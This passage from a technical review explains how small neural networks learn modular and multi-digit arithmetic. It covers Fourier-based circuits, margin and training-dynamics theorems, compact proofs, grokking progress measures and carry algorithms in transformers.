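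The first part no longer depends on the phases, but every other part of the neuron's output does. For example, the cos 2A term leads to ¼cos(w(2a−c) + φ − ψ). Neurons with the same frequency and different phases therefore share the first part but differ in the rest. Adding their outputs cancels the rest and leaves cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock algorithm's score.

Gromov draws the phases at random, so the cancellation is approximate and improves as the network gets wider. Eight neurons per frequency are enough to make the cancellation exact if φ takes the values 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and ψ takes the values 0° and 90°. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the eight neurons contribute the following to the score of candidate 2.

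| φ | ψ | Input | Input squared | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | −1.12 | 1.26 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| 90° | 0° | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.01 |
| 180° | 0° | −0.68 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 270° | 0° | −1.88 | 3.52 | 0.97 | 3.43 |
| 0° | 90° | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.97 | −0.04 |
| 90° | 90° | 1.41 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 180° | 90° | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 270° | 90° | −0.54 | 0.29 | −0.22 | −0.07 |

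Before rounding, the total is exactly 4. The same neurons give the candidate 3 a total of 2.49. These totals are four times the Clock scores of 1 and 0.62 in the earlier example.

Gromov also trained such networks, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The trained weights were periodic, and their output phases were close to the sum of the input phases. At a given width, the trained weights cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases did. Yip and colleagues object that weights with roughly one frequency per neuron do not show that a trained network follows the formula. The phase relation is stronger evidence than the frequencies alone, but it is still a pattern in the weights. The formula also works with ReLU neurons, but needs more of them to reach full accuracy.

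### Products and polynomials

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi et al., 2024) extends the formula to longer sums. To add S numbers, each neuron adds S waves and raises the total to the power S. Its output phase is the sum of the S input phases. The higher power produces many more unwanted terms, so the required width grows exponentially with S.

For multiplication, which Gromov had not been able to solve, they reorder the nonzero numbers by their discrete logarithms and handle zero separately. They then combine multiplication and addition networks to compute polynomials. One multiplication network computes each term, a sharp softmax makes its output nearly one-hot, and an addition network adds the terms.

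The combined networks solve polynomials that networks do not learn through ordinary training. Gromov reports that neither transformers nor simpler networks generalise on a³ + ab² + b, even when trained on more than 90% of the table. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that networks can learn a polynomial if it has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where each function takes a single number. Multiplication has this form because you can multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms and converting the sum back. Their experiments support this distinction between learnable and unlearnable polynomials, but they have not proved it.

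### Why the largest margin requires waves

Many weights other than Gromov's also produce a correct addition table. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why training arrives at waves. They studied the margin, the smallest lead of the correct logit over the highest wrong one across all questions. Multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 increases the margin without changing any answer, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size.

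In a network with squaring neurons, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight. Morwani and colleagues therefore measure the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes and taking the cube root of the total. They prove that, with this measure and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest possible margin has weights of the same form as Gromov's. Each neuron uses a single frequency, its three waves (for a, b and c) are equally strong, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Every frequency also appears in at least one neuron.

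The proof starts with one neuron. Its average contribution to the lead of the correct answer is proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the strengths (with phases) of its waves in a, b and c, and the sum runs over the frequencies j. Because each term multiplies three strengths, spreading them out is costly. A neuron that divides its weights evenly between two frequencies has each wave reduced by a factor of 0.71 and each product by a factor of 0.35. The two products together give only 71% of the lead that one frequency would give. A network with the largest margin must also give all the wrong answers the same logit, and this takes every frequency.

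An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues connects the margin to training. If training penalises large weights, then as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights with the lowest loss approach the largest margin. Gradient descent might never reach the lowest loss, but in Morwani and colleagues' experiments, networks with squaring neurons came close to the predicted margin. In a ReLU network with the usual weight decay, the neurons were less concentrated on a single frequency, which held about 90% of the power in a typical embedding.

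The theorem explains single-frequency neurons better than the number of frequencies. Modulo 113, it requires all 56 frequencies, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five. It does match the roughly n/2 frequencies that McCracken and colleagues found in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings.

Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for some other groups, including the groups of permutations of up to five objects (S5 is the group for five). Each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses one irreducible representation, and every irreducible representation except the trivial one appears in the network. Stander and colleagues had observed neurons of this kind on S5 but could not explain them. However, the theorem applies to S5 only if the network has at least 1,190 neurons, and the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied had 128 and used only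 two representations. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the trace or the coset account is correct, because both are compatible with neurons that use a single representation.

### From random weights to one frequency

Proving that certain weights are optimal does not show that gradient descent reaches them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyzes the training process for squaring neurons and any finite group. Training starts with logits so small that the network gives every candidate answer nearly the same probability. The loss is then almost linear in the logits, so each neuron develops as if the others were absent.

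For modular addition, each neuron increases the same sum of triple products that appears in Morwani and colleagues' proof. At each frequency, the wave in the weights for a grows in proportion to the product of the waves in the weights for b and c, and likewise for the other two. A frequency with an early advantage therefore grows faster than the rest. The total size of each set of weights is fixed, so the other frequencies shrink towards zero.

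The theorem states that, with probability one over the random starting weights, every neuron ends up with one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The proof classifies all the points where training could stop. The unwanted ones are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

When the representation consists of matrices, the neuron's Fourier coefficients are matrices too, and by the theorem their rank falls to one, so all the rows are multiples of a single row. They also align, so that the coefficient for c is proportional to the product of those for b and a. The neurons that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks have this form. Their input from a is pᵀR(a)u, their input from b is −uᵀR(b)q, and their output weight is −pᵀR(c)q, which satisfies the alignment rule. However, the theorem allows any vectors p and q, so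 it does not explain why those in the trained ReLU networks come from a small set that the group permutes, a property that makes the neurons constant on cosets.

This theorem's setting differs from ordinary training in several ways. The proof uses an approximate loss, which is guaranteed to stay close to the real one only for a limited time, while the theorem describes the limit of infinite time. A second stage of training freezes the waves and increases only their overall scale. The loss then falls to zero if the network already ranks the correct answer first on every question, a condition the paper proves only for commutative groups.

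The theorem also does not reliably predict which representations a ReLU network will learn. In the paper's experiments on the permutations of four objects, neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often, unlike in the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues.

| Result | Network | Weights it describes | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | One hidden layer, squaring neurons | Written by hand | All pairs |
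| Morwani and colleagues | The same, at least 4(p − 1) neurons for addition | Lowest cross-entropy loss with a vanishing penalty | All pairs |
| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* | The same, for any finite group | Limit of gradient training from random weights and tiny logits | All pairs |
| Nanda and colleagues' transformer, for comparison | Attention and 512 ReLU neurons | Found by 40,000 training steps with weight decay | 30% of pairs |

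The two theorems about selection assume that the network trains on the whole table, so they do not explain why a network trained on part of the table generalises to the rest.

He and colleagues had earlier analysed training on modular addition, including an extension to ReLU and an account of grokking. Their analysis writes the weights as waves from the start, which assumes nothing about the weights, since any list of p numbers can be written that way. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* nevertheless objects that this presupposes the link between waves and the task. The objection does identify something left to explain, namely what in the training data makes the frequencies develop almost independently. The paper looks for the answer in the statistics of the training examples.

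*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* describes Tian's 2025 scaling laws for the emergence of features in group arithmetic. It also describes a 2026 analysis by Marchetti and colleagues of networks that compose longer sequences. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies a tensor problem motivated by training networks with squaring neurons on modular addition.

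### Short proofs about one network

Compact proofs provide guarantees for actual trained networks, unlike theorems about idealised training. Gross and colleagues tested these proofs on the task of finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, which averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists.

These networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the list 20, 23, 5, 22, this rule would give about 76% of the attention to 23, 22% to 22 and 2% to 20. The copying step then favours 23.

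Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation on the weights that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31 |
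| Group small numbers and bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9 |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the network answers 40 for every list that ends in 22, contains a 40 and otherwise uses only 9, 22 and 40. Suppose it also does so when 17 replaces 9. Then it must answer 40 for the list 9, 17, 40, 22, because a mixture of 9 and 17 can't do more to cause a wrong answer than the worse of the two. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

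The third strategy also uses the observation that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The proof need not check a number individually if it is far enough below the maximum. It assumes that all such numbers have the most harmful effect any of them could have. This saves another factor of about 16 but reduces the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

The last two rows differ only in how they combine the bounds. Two parts of the calculation can depend on the same number in the list, and the cruder method lets each part assume a different worst value for it, which is impossible. Correcting most of these inconsistencies doubles the guarantee without revealing anything new about the network, so a guarantee may be weak more because the mathematics is crude than because the explanation is poor.

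Evidence also suggests that the guarantee depends on how well the explanation fits. Some strategies replace the matrix of attention scores with its largest component, which represents the size of the number. For a given strategy, networks in which this component was more dominant tended to get better guarantees.

Small errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple one. In the trained networks, the errors from using the simple matrices mostly do not reinforce each other. But a proof that approximates each matrix separately has to assume that the errors combine in the worst way, which makes its guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest considering typical errors instead of the worst case, as mechanistic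 estimates do.

A compact proof covers one set of weights and a specified set of inputs, so the guarantee for lists of four numbers does not extend to lists of five. It also proves accuracy without proving that the explanation is correct. A wrong explanation would normally give a weak guarantee, but two different explanations could both give good ones. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights into the networks.

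### An MLP that computes an integral

Short proofs are harder to find for networks with MLPs. Zhong and colleagues checked the MLP of a Pizza network by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues studied transformers with constant attention that add modulo 59, and explained how such an MLP works.

They first looked at the phases. Each neuron has one main frequency, and its input is approximately

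cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ),

with its own phase φ. Its output weights follow cos(wc + 2φ), with almost exactly twice the input phase. This is Gromov's phase rule with φ = ψ. The phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread roughly evenly round the circle.

With enough evenly spread neurons, the sum over neurons becomes an integral over φ. Leaving out the first factor, which is the same for all neurons at that frequency apart from its sign,

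∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once round the circle. To see why, write θ for w(a+b)/2 + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), and ReLU keeps only the half of the circle where cos θ is positive. The integral is then cos(w(a+b−c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −90° to 90°, which is ⅔. A negative first factor keeps the opposite half and gives the same result.

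A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it estimates this integral by dividing the area under the curve into rectangles, one per neuron. Each neuron's phase determines where its rectangle samples the curve, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width.

In the main network, which has four key frequencies, the rectangles differ from the true integral by 3% to 5% on average. Yip and colleagues also bounded the error without running the network on every pair. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits each rectangle's error according to how far it extends from its neuron's phase. Adding up these limits, along with the small departures from exact phase doubling, takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. The resulting bounds of 48% to 70% are loose because the calculation can't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

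Replacing neurons with fitted formulas, as Nanda and colleagues did, shows that the formulas describe the neurons well on average. The integral also explains why the neurons need those particular output weights, and it predicts a doubled phase that can be checked in other networks. In 100 of 151 networks trained with different random seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the phases closely matched the predicted doubling at every key frequency. The integral's error was below 10% for 82% of network-frequency pairs.

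The account also explains a puzzle about Pizza networks. The logits of Yip and colleagues' main network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contribution of the |x| half does fit the Pizza formula, at 0.99. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds to the logits a term proportional to

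−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

When the points for a and b are opposite each other, the Pizza signal vanishes, but cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so this term supports the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues had found circles at twice the main frequencies and thought these circles had little effect on the final network. In Yip and colleagues' network, the circles make the logits resemble those of a Clock network, so a good fit to the Clock formula does not show that a network multiplies in its attention heads.

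Yip and colleagues bound the error in the integral, but their bound does not guarantee that the network's sums are correct. At a single frequency modulo 59, the correct answer scores higher than the best wrong answer by less than 1% of the signal, so an error of 48% could easily reverse their order. The proof also assumes constant attention, so it does not cover the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered.

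## Watching the algorithm form during training

Once researchers know the algorithm a trained network uses, they can measure how much of it was present earlier in training. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly as a mechanism forms, before the mechanism's effect shows in test performance. Nanda and colleagues defined two for modular addition by taking ablations from their analysis of the trained network and applying them to earlier checkpoints.

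### Restricted and excluded loss

Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. If a Fourier circuit is growing, restricted loss should fall, even while the full network still fails on inputs outside the training set.

Excluded loss is the loss after the opposite ablation, which removes the five key frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training data. Memorised answers shouldn't depend on those frequencies, so the ablation should hardly affect a network that only memorises. If the network begins to use the circuit to answer the training questions, excluded loss should rise. This change doesn't show up in ordinary training loss, because both methods answer the training questions correctly.

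### Three phases of training

The two measures divide the training of the main network into three phases. Each epoch is a single training step.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

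During circuit formation, training and test loss are both flat, so they don't show that the network is changing its method. The sum of the squared weights falls gradually in this phase and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases.

Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the memorised material interferes with the circuit on new questions. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a lead of 5 in the logits, but the memorised material gives some wrong answer an advantage of 8, so the network answers incorrectly. If weight decay halves the memorised part, that advantage falls to 4 and the network answers correctly. The answer can switch abruptly even though both parts change gradually, and many questions may switch at around the same time. On the training questions, the memorised material supports the correct answer, so accuracy there stays perfect.

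The networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell sharply together.

The measures are limited because they depend on the finished circuit. The key frequencies differ from one run to the next, so the restricted loss at epoch 2,000 can be computed only after training the network to the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that progress measures are typically applied retroactively in this way. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and do not predict when the jump will come.

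The measures don't always give an early signal either. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers are both even or both odd. They adapted restricted loss to this task and found that it began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs.

Even a long lead is weak evidence by itself. Sivasankar (2026) points out in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* that memorisation came before grokking in all 179 of the runs that grokked, so anything that changes while a network fits its training data will also come before grokking. The evidence for restricted and excluded loss is stronger, because ablations of the finished network show that its answers depend on the frequencies these losses track.

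### Why weight decay might favour the circuit

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason for the change of method. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training minimises

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²,

where α sets the strength of weight decay. After a network has memorised its training set, larger logits still reduce the first term, but larger weights increase the second. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, the network can lower the total by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorised answers.

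On this account, grokking needs a circuit that generalises, is more efficient than memorisation and is slower to learn. To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues simulated two lookup tables, one that generalised and one that gave wrong answers to the test questions. Gradient descent controlled only how strongly each table contributed. With all three conditions, the simulation grokked. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell without delay.

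The amount of data matters because memorising another example requires larger weights, while a general rule already covers it. The two methods should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. To test the premise, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data for the Fourier circuit to dominate. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks did not.

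The account also predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network that has generalised continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorisation becomes more efficient again and should return, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table, then on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell abruptly from near perfect to near zero. The strength of weight decay barely affected the final accuracy. They had predicted this because weight decay penalises memorisation and generalisation by the same rule. Neural networks often forget when their training data changes, but here the subsets contained no new examples.

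Near the critical size, the two methods might coexist and give intermediate accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended this way, including one with 83% test accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory also allows a network to end up using only one method.

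The account doesn't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. It also relies on weight decay, although grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, as weight decay does. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses grokking without weight decay in a simpler statistical setting, where a model can learn the relevant feature almost correctly and still test badly because it has also fitted irrelevant features. This is similar to how memorised material obscures the Fourier circuit before cleanup.

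### Other explanations of the delay

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, increased the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold in networks that compose permutations of five objects, and the delay changed by a factor of only 1.10. This is evidence against the proposal that the delay is a random walk among solutions that fit the training data, since more noise should change the length of such a walk. Most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without "slingshots", the sudden spikes in the loss to which another proposal attributes grokking, so the spikes can't be necessary. They may still help when there is no weight decay.

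A third explanation, proposed by Liu and colleagues in *Omnigrok*, is that a network generalises when the total size of its weights shrinks into a suitable range. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that Varma and colleagues reverse cause and effect, arguing that the efficient circuit allows the weights to shrink.

Experiments that control the weight norm appear to conflict. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), none of six networks grokked when their norm was frozen or their weight decay switched off, while all three unmodified networks did. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the norm above its usual value at grokking only delays generalisation, and that this delay can look like prevention if training stops too soon. The six networks were trained for a limited number of steps, so they may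 have grokked later. The second paper also found that the delay did not fully carry over to a parity task.

Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs at different points on the plateau, then restored it and recorded when the network generalised. Early changes had no consistent effect. From about the middle of the plateau, stronger weight decay brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. In the parity-matching networks, the total norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau, so a slow fall in the norm is unlikely to explain the delay there.

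In Kumar and colleagues' lazy-to-rich account, a network first fits the data with its final layer while keeping its internal features nearly fixed, then switches to learning new features. The features should therefore improve little before the switch. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) instead found that the features improved continuously before grokking, but more slowly than the final layer adapted to the training data. They found this on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity (finding whether a few relevant inputs contain an odd number of ones). They also argue that the delay Liu and colleagues induced on images of handwritten digits was an artefact of an unusual training set-up, which first made the features worse.

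Jeong and colleagues describe the delay before grokking as a search for suitable features, which they can calculate before training for group composition. Each coordinate of the embedding assigns a number to each of the 120 permutations, so it is a vector in a 120-dimensional space. The entries of a four-dimensional irreducible representation span only a 16-dimensional subspace. Confining the embeddings to such a subspace reduced the median grokking step from 64,050 to 150, but random subspaces of the same dimension did not help.

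They also restricted networks to features that can't distinguish all the elements. If a network has only the parity of a and b (whether each is an even or odd permutation), it can compute only the parity of ab. This leaves 60 candidates, so its accuracy can't exceed about 1/60. The trained networks answered 149 of the 8,640 test pairs correctly, the number the theory gives for that split of the data. In networks without this restriction, parity made up 96% of the group-related part of the logits at step 10,000, so most of what the networks had learned about the group was of little use for the task.

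Giving a network the right features may speed up learning without showing what causes the ordinary delay. Jeong and colleagues ran a better test. At step 5,000, they rotated the embeddings towards the subspace and changed nothing else, which cut the delay by a factor of 2.2. However, pushing the embeddings away from the subspace had no lasting effect, because the networks recovered within 1,400 steps, so closeness to the subspace isn't a simple measure of how much training remains. The search account also allows weight decay to play a role, and weight decay accounted for most of the variation in delay when they varied it along with the noise.

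### Measures for less familiar mechanisms

Furuta and colleagues looked for measures that don't require a complete circuit. Fourier Frequency Density is the fraction of cosine and sine components in a weight matrix that are more than half as strong as the strongest component of their kind. Modulo 97, there are 48 cosines and 48 sines, so if five frequencies are strong in both, the density is 10/96, or about 0.10. Fourier Coefficient Ratio divides the weaker of the cosine and sine by the stronger at each frequency and averages the results, so it is low when one kind dominates.

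The density and the ratio can both fall as test accuracy improves, but density suits addition and the ratio suits multiplication. In multiplication, the embeddings use all frequencies about equally and mostly as cosines. The discrete-logarithm circuit that Nguyen later found would explain this. A wave over the exponents with an even frequency has the same value at a and −a, so it consists only of cosines when the numbers are in their usual order. Three of the four frequencies in Nguyen's network were even. The ratio therefore seems to detect the circuit indirectly, because the usual order of the numbers obscures it. For polynomials that do not factorise, Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern to measure.

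Sivasankar tested how much the ordering of the numbers matters by counting how many neurons share the same strongest frequency in networks trained on multiplication. In all 60 networks, this agreement crossed a fixed threshold earlier with the numbers in discrete-logarithm order than in the usual order or a random one. Modulo 113, a signal appeared before grokking in 15 of 20 networks with the discrete-logarithm order and in none with the usual order. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the researcher is using the wrong coordinates.

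Chou and colleagues' measures need only the correct labels. One compares the network's accuracy with that of a new linear classifier trained on the network's last internal representation. If the new classifier does better, the representation contains information about the classes that the network's final layer isn't using yet. Another measure finds the smallest number of random dimensions that keeps the classes separable. These measures can be used on different tasks and architectures, but they don't identify the algorithm.

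The definition of grokking has to change for language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that a model usually sees each text about once and is tested on tasks quite unlike its training task, so there is no clear moment when it has fitted its training set but fails on a matching test set. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation using pairs of sentences that isolate a point of grammar, and criticises earlier work for defining grokking by training loss without held-out data. Late improvement on such a test may only mean that a skill takes longer to learn. To show that a circuit replaced memorised answers, researchers would need a measure like excluded loss, which requires some knowledge of the circuit.

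### What would count as prediction

A rule for predicting grokking should be fixed in advance, use only information available before the jump, and be judged by its error on runs not used to fit it. It should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the average grokking time of other runs with the same settings. Sivasankar's measure is less accurate than that guess on most tasks. The step at which it gives a signal had a correlation of only 0.18 with the step at which grokking occurred. On eight of nine tasks, the gap between the two steps varied more than the grokking step itself, so adding the average gap to the signal step would give a worse forecast than using the average grokking step. Sivasankar, who withdrew an earlier claim that the measure predicts grokking, suggests that a useful predictor would have to track the decay of the memorised solution as well as the growth of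 the circuit.

Several papers instead predict the delay from the training settings. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) models the delay as the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights from their size at memorisation to their size after generalisation. Doubling weight decay should therefore halve the delay, and the paper reports close agreement across 293 runs. From a fit to 297 runs, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) estimates that doubling weight decay brings generalisation forward by only about 36%, and that the share of data used for training has a stronger effect. The two papers measure slightly different times, which may explain part of the disagreement. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits separate laws for memorisation and generalisation times and uses them to predict which model sizes will grok.

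*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* calibrates a law on one group of settings and uses it to predict the delay in 26 other runs. The average error is 17.7%, although the delays differ by a factor of up to 41. Delays vary by about 20% between runs with identical settings, so the law predicts the effect of the settings about as well as this variation allows. It can't be expected to predict which of two such runs will grok first.

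Jeong and colleagues predicted the delay from how closely the initial embeddings matched the right subspace. They fitted their formula only to networks initialized closer to that subspace than usual. For ordinary networks, the formula gave a median delay of 63,158 steps, and the observed median was 64,050. But individual networks took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps, and the formula's exponent changed from 3.2 to 4.4 with a different set of random seeds.

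## Multi-digit addition and multiplication

The networks that add modulo 113 receive each number as a single token and output the whole answer at once. In ordinary arithmetic, a network reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. Each column of a sum has only 100 possible pairs of digits, few enough to memorise, but the correct digit in the answer also depends on any carry from the column to its right.

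In 445 + 555, the units add up to 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The tens then add up to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, as do the hundreds, so the carry reaches the leading digit and the answer is 1000. In 444 + 555, nothing carries and the answer is 999. People add from right to left, so they know the carry when they reach each column. A network that outputs the leading digit first has to compute the carries beforehand, because the leading digit can depend on the units.

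### A one-layer network that adds

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. They concluded that the model computes each answer digit separately, using three subtasks. Base Add adds a column's two digits modulo 10. Make Carry 1 checks whether the digits add up to 10 or more. Make Sum 9 checks whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right would pass through.

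Just before the network writes a digit, its heads attend to three neighbouring columns. One head does Base Add on the digit's own column, another does Make Carry 1 and Make Sum 9 on the next column to the right, and the last does Make Carry 1 on the column after that. The MLP then combines the three heads' results, which have 10, 3 and 2 possible values, making 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest, but did not test, that the MLP has memorised the correct digit for each combination.

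Their ablations support the rest of the account. When they removed the attention output at one position, the usual result was a single wrong digit, the next one due. Replacing the Base Add head's output with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. (An appendix gives a loss of 4.7 and numbers the head differently.)

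A network that computes each digit using at most the two columns to its right can solve 45 + 55, where the hundreds digit depends on the units. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on the units, three columns away. The hundreds add up to 9 and the tens don't produce a carry by themselves, so the network outputs 0 for the thousands digit instead of 1. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would fail on such sums, and then confirmed that it did.

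The exact error is less certain. For 555 + 446, their pseudocode gives 0001, but a later paper on the same kind of network reports the answer as 0901. A network would produce 0901 if it computed each carry using only the digits one column to the right.

### Resolving long carries

In the later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) found that adding heads or hard training examples did not fix the one-layer network, but adding a second layer did. The algorithm they derived from the improved networks gives each column one of three statuses: 1 if its digits add up to at least 10, 0 if they total at most 8, and "uncertain" if they total 9. The units column is never uncertain, because nothing carries into it.

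The algorithm combines the columns' statuses from left to right. If the running status is uncertain, the algorithm replaces it with the next column's status, and otherwise keeps it. For 445 + 555, the statuses are uncertain, uncertain and 1, so the combined status is 1 and the leading digit is 1. For 444 + 555, the units column's status counts as 0, so the leading digit is 0. Every other answer digit is its column's Base Add plus the resolved carry from the column to its right, modulo 10.

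Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks, with roughly 10 million parameters each, to add, subtract or do both. They altered 60% of the training questions to include more hard cases such as long carries, which are rare in random sums. The table shows some of the networks that only add, all with three heads per layer.

| Digits per number | Layers | Errors per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
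| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

Of the 46 networks, 27 could add and made fewer than ten errors per million. In all 27, an automated search found a component for every addition subtask, at a position where the algorithm could use it. The search covers only parts of this algorithm, so it could miss other things the networks do. Quirke and colleagues therefore tested whether the parts they had found were enough. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 combinations of component and position and replaced the rest with their average activations. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random combinations instead. When they used activations from other questions as replacements, which is a harsher test, it kept 62%.

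They studied the carry more closely in four networks. When they patched activations to change only the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. Several heads deliver the carry, so removing any one of them has little effect. In networks that also subtract, this redundancy had caused the search to miss some heads. With only the identified parts, a six-digit network kept about half its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. Restoring about ten missed heads raised this to at least 94%. Patching one of these heads barely changed the answer, but patching the group changed it every time.

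Some findings do not match the algorithm. The outputs of the relevant heads form three clusters, one for each status, but the patching tests suggest that each column's own carry is only 0 or 1. Probes also found the settled carry two or three tokens later than expected, near the position where the network uses it. Quirke and colleagues do not claim to have found a head that selects the deciding column.

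In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division of work in two-layer networks that read the whole sum at once. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns need a carry, and the final MLP adds it. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied a pretrained model that also prepares later digits in advance.

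### What ordinary training misses in multiplication

In multiplication, a column can contain several products. Their sum plus the incoming carry is the column's running total. The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the units column totals 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column totals 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so 0 goes into the answer and 1 carries over. The hundreds column totals 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, a column can have up to four products and a carry can reach 35.

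In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the units first, so the network did not have to compute the carries in advance. It got only about 1% of whole answers right, although 81% of individual digits were correct. Neither longer training nor using 12 layers and 8 heads helped.

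The network first learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for multiplication by a single digit, where the units and leading digits are the easiest to learn.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same architecture with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example included written working, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. After every epoch, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer were left. The resulting network answered all 1,000 test questions correctly without writing any working.

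### Storing and retrieving partial products

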